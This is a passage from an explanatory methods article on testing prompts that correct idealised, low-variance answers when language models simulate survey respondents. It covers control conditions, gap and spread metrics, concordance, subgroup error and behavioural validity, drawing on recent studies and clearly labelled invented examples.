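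The same study also ran the Spanish questionnaire 100 times on GPT-4o without any student description. The averages were 3.60 for extraversion, 2.74 for neuroticism, 1.35 for psychoticism and, after reverse-scoring, 3.97 for the Lie scale. Adding personas moved all four averages further from those of the real students, before anyone had tried to correct the tone. GPT-4o had written the descriptions itself, and perhaps it mostly invented quiet, earnest young people. These results come from one old model with six questions per scale, and the human sample consisted of volunteers, about 79 per cent of them women.

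## How to test an instruction against human answers

None of the experiments described so far includes everything a good test of an anti-alignment instruction needs. Some had no human answers for comparison, and others lacked a plain prompt or irrelevant text as a control. The missing parts are fairly ordinary, and only the human sample is expensive.

### People, personas and items

The human sample should come first, so that the researcher can build the simulated population to match it. Suppose 400 people fill in a Big Five questionnaire and give their age, sex and occupation. The researcher writes one persona from each record, so both populations have the same makeup and every simulated respondent has a human counterpart.

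The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tried a more detailed version of this design. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested "digital twins" of people on Pew's survey panel. Each twin had a panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

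A test of an anti-alignment instruction should leave participants' earlier answers on similar subjects out of the personas. If a persona already lists someone's worries, the model has little room to idealise that person, so the instruction has little to correct. Leaving these answers out also protects participants' privacy. In the Pew sample that Wang and colleagues analysed, four demographic details were enough to single out 0.1 per cent of people, eight earlier answers 18 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

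The model should receive the same item wording and answer scale as the people did. The number of items per prompt should also stay fixed, because it affected the scores in Salecha and colleagues' experiment.

A small human sample makes the target uncertain. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them true, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers treated 74 of these people as a pilot sample and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392. An average from 74 people has a margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for 1,392.

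Choi and colleagues used the pilot to statistically correct the averages of four simulations. For the false claims, all four corrected averages were 2.11 or 2.12, while the true figure was 2.04. Presumably the 74 people in the pilot happened to average about 2.12. An instruction tuned to a small pilot could have the same kind of error.

Researchers should set some items aside until the wording of the instruction is final. A researcher who tries twenty wordings on the same items will probably find one that fits them by luck. When Chapala and colleagues tried their rewording on new questions in Europe, it reliably helped in fewer than half of the cases. With ten items per trait, five could be used to choose the wording and five for the final test, with forward and reverse-keyed items in both sets.

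The researcher can also split the 400 people at random, using one half to choose the wording and the other half for the final comparison.

### With the instruction, without it, and with something neutral

Every persona should answer under at least three conditions: the plain prompt, the prompt with the anti-alignment instruction, and the prompt with a neutral instruction of equal length. Here is a neutral text that could go with the example instruction from the first section:

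> Answer as this person would on an ordinary day. Read each statement to the end before you choose a number from the scale. Give one number for each statement and no other text.

Both texts have 36 words and begin with the same sentence. If they shift the answers equally, the warning against flattering answers had no effect of its own.

Wang and colleagues used a control of this kind for personas. They gave models a real respondent's earlier answers and added that person's demographic record, someone else's record, a census record or an invented persona. The respondent's own record improved estimates for the whole population, but for open-weight models (those anyone can download), most of the improvement remained when a census record or an invented persona replaced it. Without these controls, the researchers could have credited the person's details with an improvement that almost any plausible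 profile would have produced. Researchers testing an anti-alignment instruction could make the same mistake.

A test should include several anti-alignment instructions with roughly the same meaning, and the researcher should report all of them along with the model version and the date. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's answers changed with small changes to the prompt, and that the same prompt gave different results three months later. If one wording works and two close paraphrases don't, the researcher has learned little about the technique.

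Testing an instruction on one model isn't enough either. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the US and Canada. The models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

### Scoring the average and the spread

The standardised gap already expresses how far the simulated average is from the human one. To score an instruction, the researcher compares the size of the gap with and without it:

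share of gap closed = 1 − |gap with the instruction| / |gap without it|

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't count. A share of 100 per cent means the simulated and human averages now match. Zero means they are no closer, either because the simulated average didn't move or because it is now equally far off on the other side. A negative share means the simulated average is now further from the human one.

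The share of the gap closed is unreliable when the starting gap is small. Before Choi and colleagues' statistical correction, one of their simulations was 0.27 points below people on the false claims. Afterwards it was 0.08 above, so the correction closed 70 per cent of the gap. Another simulation went from only 0.03 below to 0.08 above, which gives a share of −167 per cent. Both have the same small final error, so researchers should always report the gaps next to the share.

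The gap without the instruction can be measured using either the plain prompt or the neutral one. In an invented example, the gap is −1.0 with the plain prompt, −0.8 with the neutral prompt and −0.25 with the anti-alignment instruction. The instruction then closes 75 per cent of the plain-prompt gap and 69 per cent of the neutral-prompt gap. The first figure matters to someone who just wants better answers, while the second is better evidence that the model responded to the instruction's content.

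Neither figure describes how much the simulated people differ from one another. For that, the researcher needs the spread ratio:

spread ratio = simulated standard deviation / human standard deviation

A spread ratio of 1 means that simulated people vary as much as real ones, and a lower ratio means variance compression. The Pew Research Center notes that AI estimates tend to understate public disagreement. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that some answers in Pew's own test of digital twins came out as nearly universal. If 60 per cent of real people and 98 per cent of simulated people agree with a statement (invented figures), the standard deviations of the yes/no answers are 0.49 and 0.14, and the spread ratio is 0.29.

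### A worked example

The following results are invented. An instruction improves one trait and overcorrects another.

| | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| Human standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Simulated mean without the instruction | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Simulated mean with the instruction | 2.80 | 3.04 |
| Standardised gap without it | −1.0 | +0.5 |
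| Standardised gap with it | −0.25 | −0.7 |
| Share of gap closed | 75% | −40% |
| Simulated standard deviation, with and without | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Spread ratio, with and without | 0.375 | 0.50 |

With the instruction, the average neuroticism score is fairly close to the human average, but the simulated sample has too few high scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, about 11 per cent of real respondents score above 4, compared with only about 1 in 30,000 simulated respondents. A researcher studying how very anxious people respond to, say, a public health message would have virtually nobody to study.

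On conscientiousness, the simulated people were half a standard deviation too diligent and are now 0.7 too careless.

Averaging the signed gaps over the two traits would hide this. Suppose the researcher first reverses the sign for neuroticism, as Okada and colleagues do. The gaps without the instruction are then +1.0 and +0.5, which average +0.75. With the instruction they are +0.25 and −0.7, which average −0.225. The overcorrection on one trait cancels the remaining flattery on the other, and the instruction seems to have closed 70 per cent of the gap.

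Averaging the gaps with their signs unchanged produces a different mistake. The average goes from −0.25 to −0.475, which wrongly suggests that the instruction nearly doubled the error. The average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs, falls by about 37 per cent, from 0.75 to 0.475. This is a fairer summary, but it still doesn't show that conscientiousness got worse, so the results for each trait need to appear separately.

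### Good averages with the wrong relationships

Simulated answers can match every human average without relating to one another as people's answers do. Choi and colleagues had a model rate the COVID-19 claims one at a time as each of the 1,392 people, using a detailed profile and five pilot respondents as examples. The model averaged 2.02 for the false claims and 3.13 for the true ones, compared with 2.04 and 3.13 for the human respondents. These averages left almost nothing for an instruction to correct.

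The researchers then measured how well each person told true claims from false ones by subtracting their average rating for false claims from their average rating for true ones. The simulated and real scores correlated at only 0.27. The simulation was also mediocre at reproducing how this ability relates to twelve other characteristics, such as age, education and faith in intuition. Errors of this kind can reverse a study's conclusion. In Bisbee and colleagues' data, relationships changed sign in about 32 per cent of cases.

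To compare the twelve human correlations with the simulated ones, Choi and colleagues used the concordance correlation coefficient. With x for the human values and y for the simulated ones, it is:

concordance = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two lists rise and fall together, and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, concordance falls when the simulated relationships are too weak or too strong. In the invented example from the student samples, where every simulated correlation was half as strong as the human one, the ordinary correlation was 1 but the concordance was about 0.79. Concordance is therefore better for testing an instruction, because an instruction could easily weaken every relationship without changing their order.

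The simulation with nearly perfect averages had a concordance of 0.61. The best result, 0.85, came from a model that the researchers had trained on the answers of the 74 pilot respondents. If a researcher has collected a pilot sample to test a prompt, training a model on those answers or using them to adjust the simulated results may work better than any instruction.

### Errors in groups

The best model's concordance of 0.85 fell to 0.40 among the 215 conservatives in the Korean sample. With so few people, the estimate is imprecise (the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.00 to 0.65), but the drop illustrates why groups should be tested separately. The simplest measure is subgroup error, the average size of the gap between simulated and human answers across all groups.

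Subgroup error needs a baseline. Suppose, in another invented example, that women average 3.2 on neuroticism and men 2.8, while simulated women average 3.5 and simulated men 2.6. The errors are 0.3 and 0.2 points, or 0.25 on average. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the overall human average is 3.0, and using it for both groups would give an error of only 0.2. The model correctly gives women the higher average, but it exaggerates the difference so much that its estimates are less accurate than ignoring gender and using the overall average.

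Ratto found roughly this across questions on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The survey's overall average would have predicted particular groups' answers more accurately than the models did. The models' errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Any test of an anti-alignment instruction should include this crude comparison with the overall average, because an instruction that halves subgroup error could still leave it higher than the error from using that average.

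Researchers disagree about whether models usually exaggerate or understate differences between demographic groups. Pew's digital twins tended to exaggerate them, while Wang and colleagues found that models made groups look more alike than they are. The two results are compatible, since Wang and colleagues' Pew questions came from a 2019 survey on economic inequality and most of their models were small and open-weight. The subject of the questions seems to matter a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' data, models kept differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. Ratto likewise found that differences were compressed on some topics and exaggerated on others.

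An instruction against approved answers could therefore bring simulated group differences closer to the human ones on one topic and further from them on another. It may also affect some groups much more than others, as Chapala and colleagues' preamble did.

Even a correct group difference can come from a stereotype. When Wang and colleagues combined one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic record, the group differences in the model's answers mainly followed the demographic record. Such a model can reproduce a well-known difference between religious groups, for example, without representing any of their members well.

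Comparisons for small groups need care because the human figures are uncertain too. The survey company Verasight tested simulated respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* and found errors of up to 30 percentage points in small subgroups, although the overall figures for presidential approval and party vote were promising. In a subgroup of 50 people, a human result near 50 per cent already has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Wang and colleagues therefore count a human difference between groups only if it is at least 5 percentage points and its 95 per cent interval excludes zero. Researchers could use the same rule to avoid crediting or blaming an instruction for noise in the human data.

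### Another human sample as the limit

A simulation can't be expected to match a human sample better than another sample from the same population would. The researcher can estimate this limit by comparing the two halves of the human sample on every measure. If each random half has 200 people, their averages on a trait will differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations about 95 per cent of the time. The remaining neuroticism gap of −0.25 in the worked example is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but a gap of −0.15 would be hard to distinguish from no gap.

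The limit is especially useful for correlations, where even people fall well short of a perfect match. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, a held-out group of real employees matched the full sample only a little better than the simulated employees did. When a sample is too small to split, resampling can help. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, which compares 28 models with a US survey on 52 attitudes, Barrie and Cerina (2026) repeatedly drew new samples from the human data to estimate how much the human correlations vary.

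In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how well a simulation covers a population, using the distances between real respondents as a baseline. They treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point and found the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to capture the people the simulation represents worst, and divided it by the same figure for the distance between real respondents. A result near 1 means the simulation covers the population about as well as another human sample. Higher values mean some real people have no close simulated equivalent.

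On the World Values Survey, where lower scores are better, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer at random from the human results for that question scored 1.16, so the models did worse than a method that doesn't try to make a person's answers fit together. Stronger models and more reasoning did bring some scores close to 1.16 or below it.

Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the simulated answers so that the distribution for every question matched the human one. An anti-alignment instruction could hardly do better on the distributions, since this adjustment would remove flattery from all 100 questions. The scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04, although it had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same people they tested it on. Correcting the distributions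 closed a good part of the gap to the human limit, but the rest depends on which answers occur together in the same person.

A simulation's agreement with itself is no substitute for comparing it with human answers. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a survey on plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran in three consecutive weeks with real participants and with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When the models generated whole batches of respondents from one prompt, the results passed 59 per cent of the consistency checks between weeks. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75 per cent. Starting with a varied set of personas and expanding it raised it to 86 per cent, almost the same as the 87 per cent for people.

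Agreement with the human samples, which served as the standard, stayed below 0.50 under nearly all conditions. An anti-alignment instruction could likewise lower agreeableness by the same amount every week, in every model, and still lower it too far. Repeated runs are worth doing because an unstable effect is useless, but they can't replace comparison with human answers.

### Scores and behaviour

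An instruction could pass all these tests and still not produce simulated people who behave realistically. Song and colleagues compared eight models' questionnaire scores with how likely the models were to give various replies to everyday requests. A long and a short Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The ranking based on replies correlated at only 0.26 with the long questionnaire and 0.11 with the short one. These figures are noisy because they rest on just five traits, but the researchers found a similar result for the ten values they also measured.

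When people filled in the short questionnaire, their scores predicted which replies they considered similar to their own thinking. This suggests that the replies are not a poor measure of personality. In the models, the link between questionnaire and reply was mostly missing.

Song and colleagues found that giving models a demographic description changed their questionnaire answers in ways that resembled real differences between people, but they found no such changes in the likelihood of the replies. An anti-alignment instruction is also part of the prompt, so it too might affect only the questionnaire answers, although nobody seems to have checked.

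In other tasks, a personality description does change behaviour, but sometimes in the wrong direction. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, gave older models personalities and tested them in two classic experiments. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers another a share of 10 dollars, and the second player can accept or reject the offer. In the Milgram experiment, an authority figure orders a participant to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks, which are in fact fake.

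More agreeable people are more likely to accept an unfair offer, and so were the more agreeable simulated players. More open people also accept unfair offers more often, but the models were more likely to reject them as openness rose. In the Milgram experiment, agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, perhaps because refusing means defying the experimenter. GPT-4o's most agreeable characters instead stopped at level 5.5 on average, while its least agreeable ones went on to level 33.9. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same reversal. The researchers suspect that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the character was.

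Suppose an anti-alignment instruction made GPT-4o's simulated people less agreeable, and their questionnaire scores then matched the human average. If the Milgram result carries over, they would also become more willing to give shocks. Their average behaviour might even become more realistic, because GPT-4o without an assigned personality stopped earlier than people did. But the more agreeable characters would still be the ones who refuse, whereas more agreeable people are more likely to obey. Anyone planning to use simulated people in a negotiation or obedience study should therefore test the instruction on a similar task that has human results.
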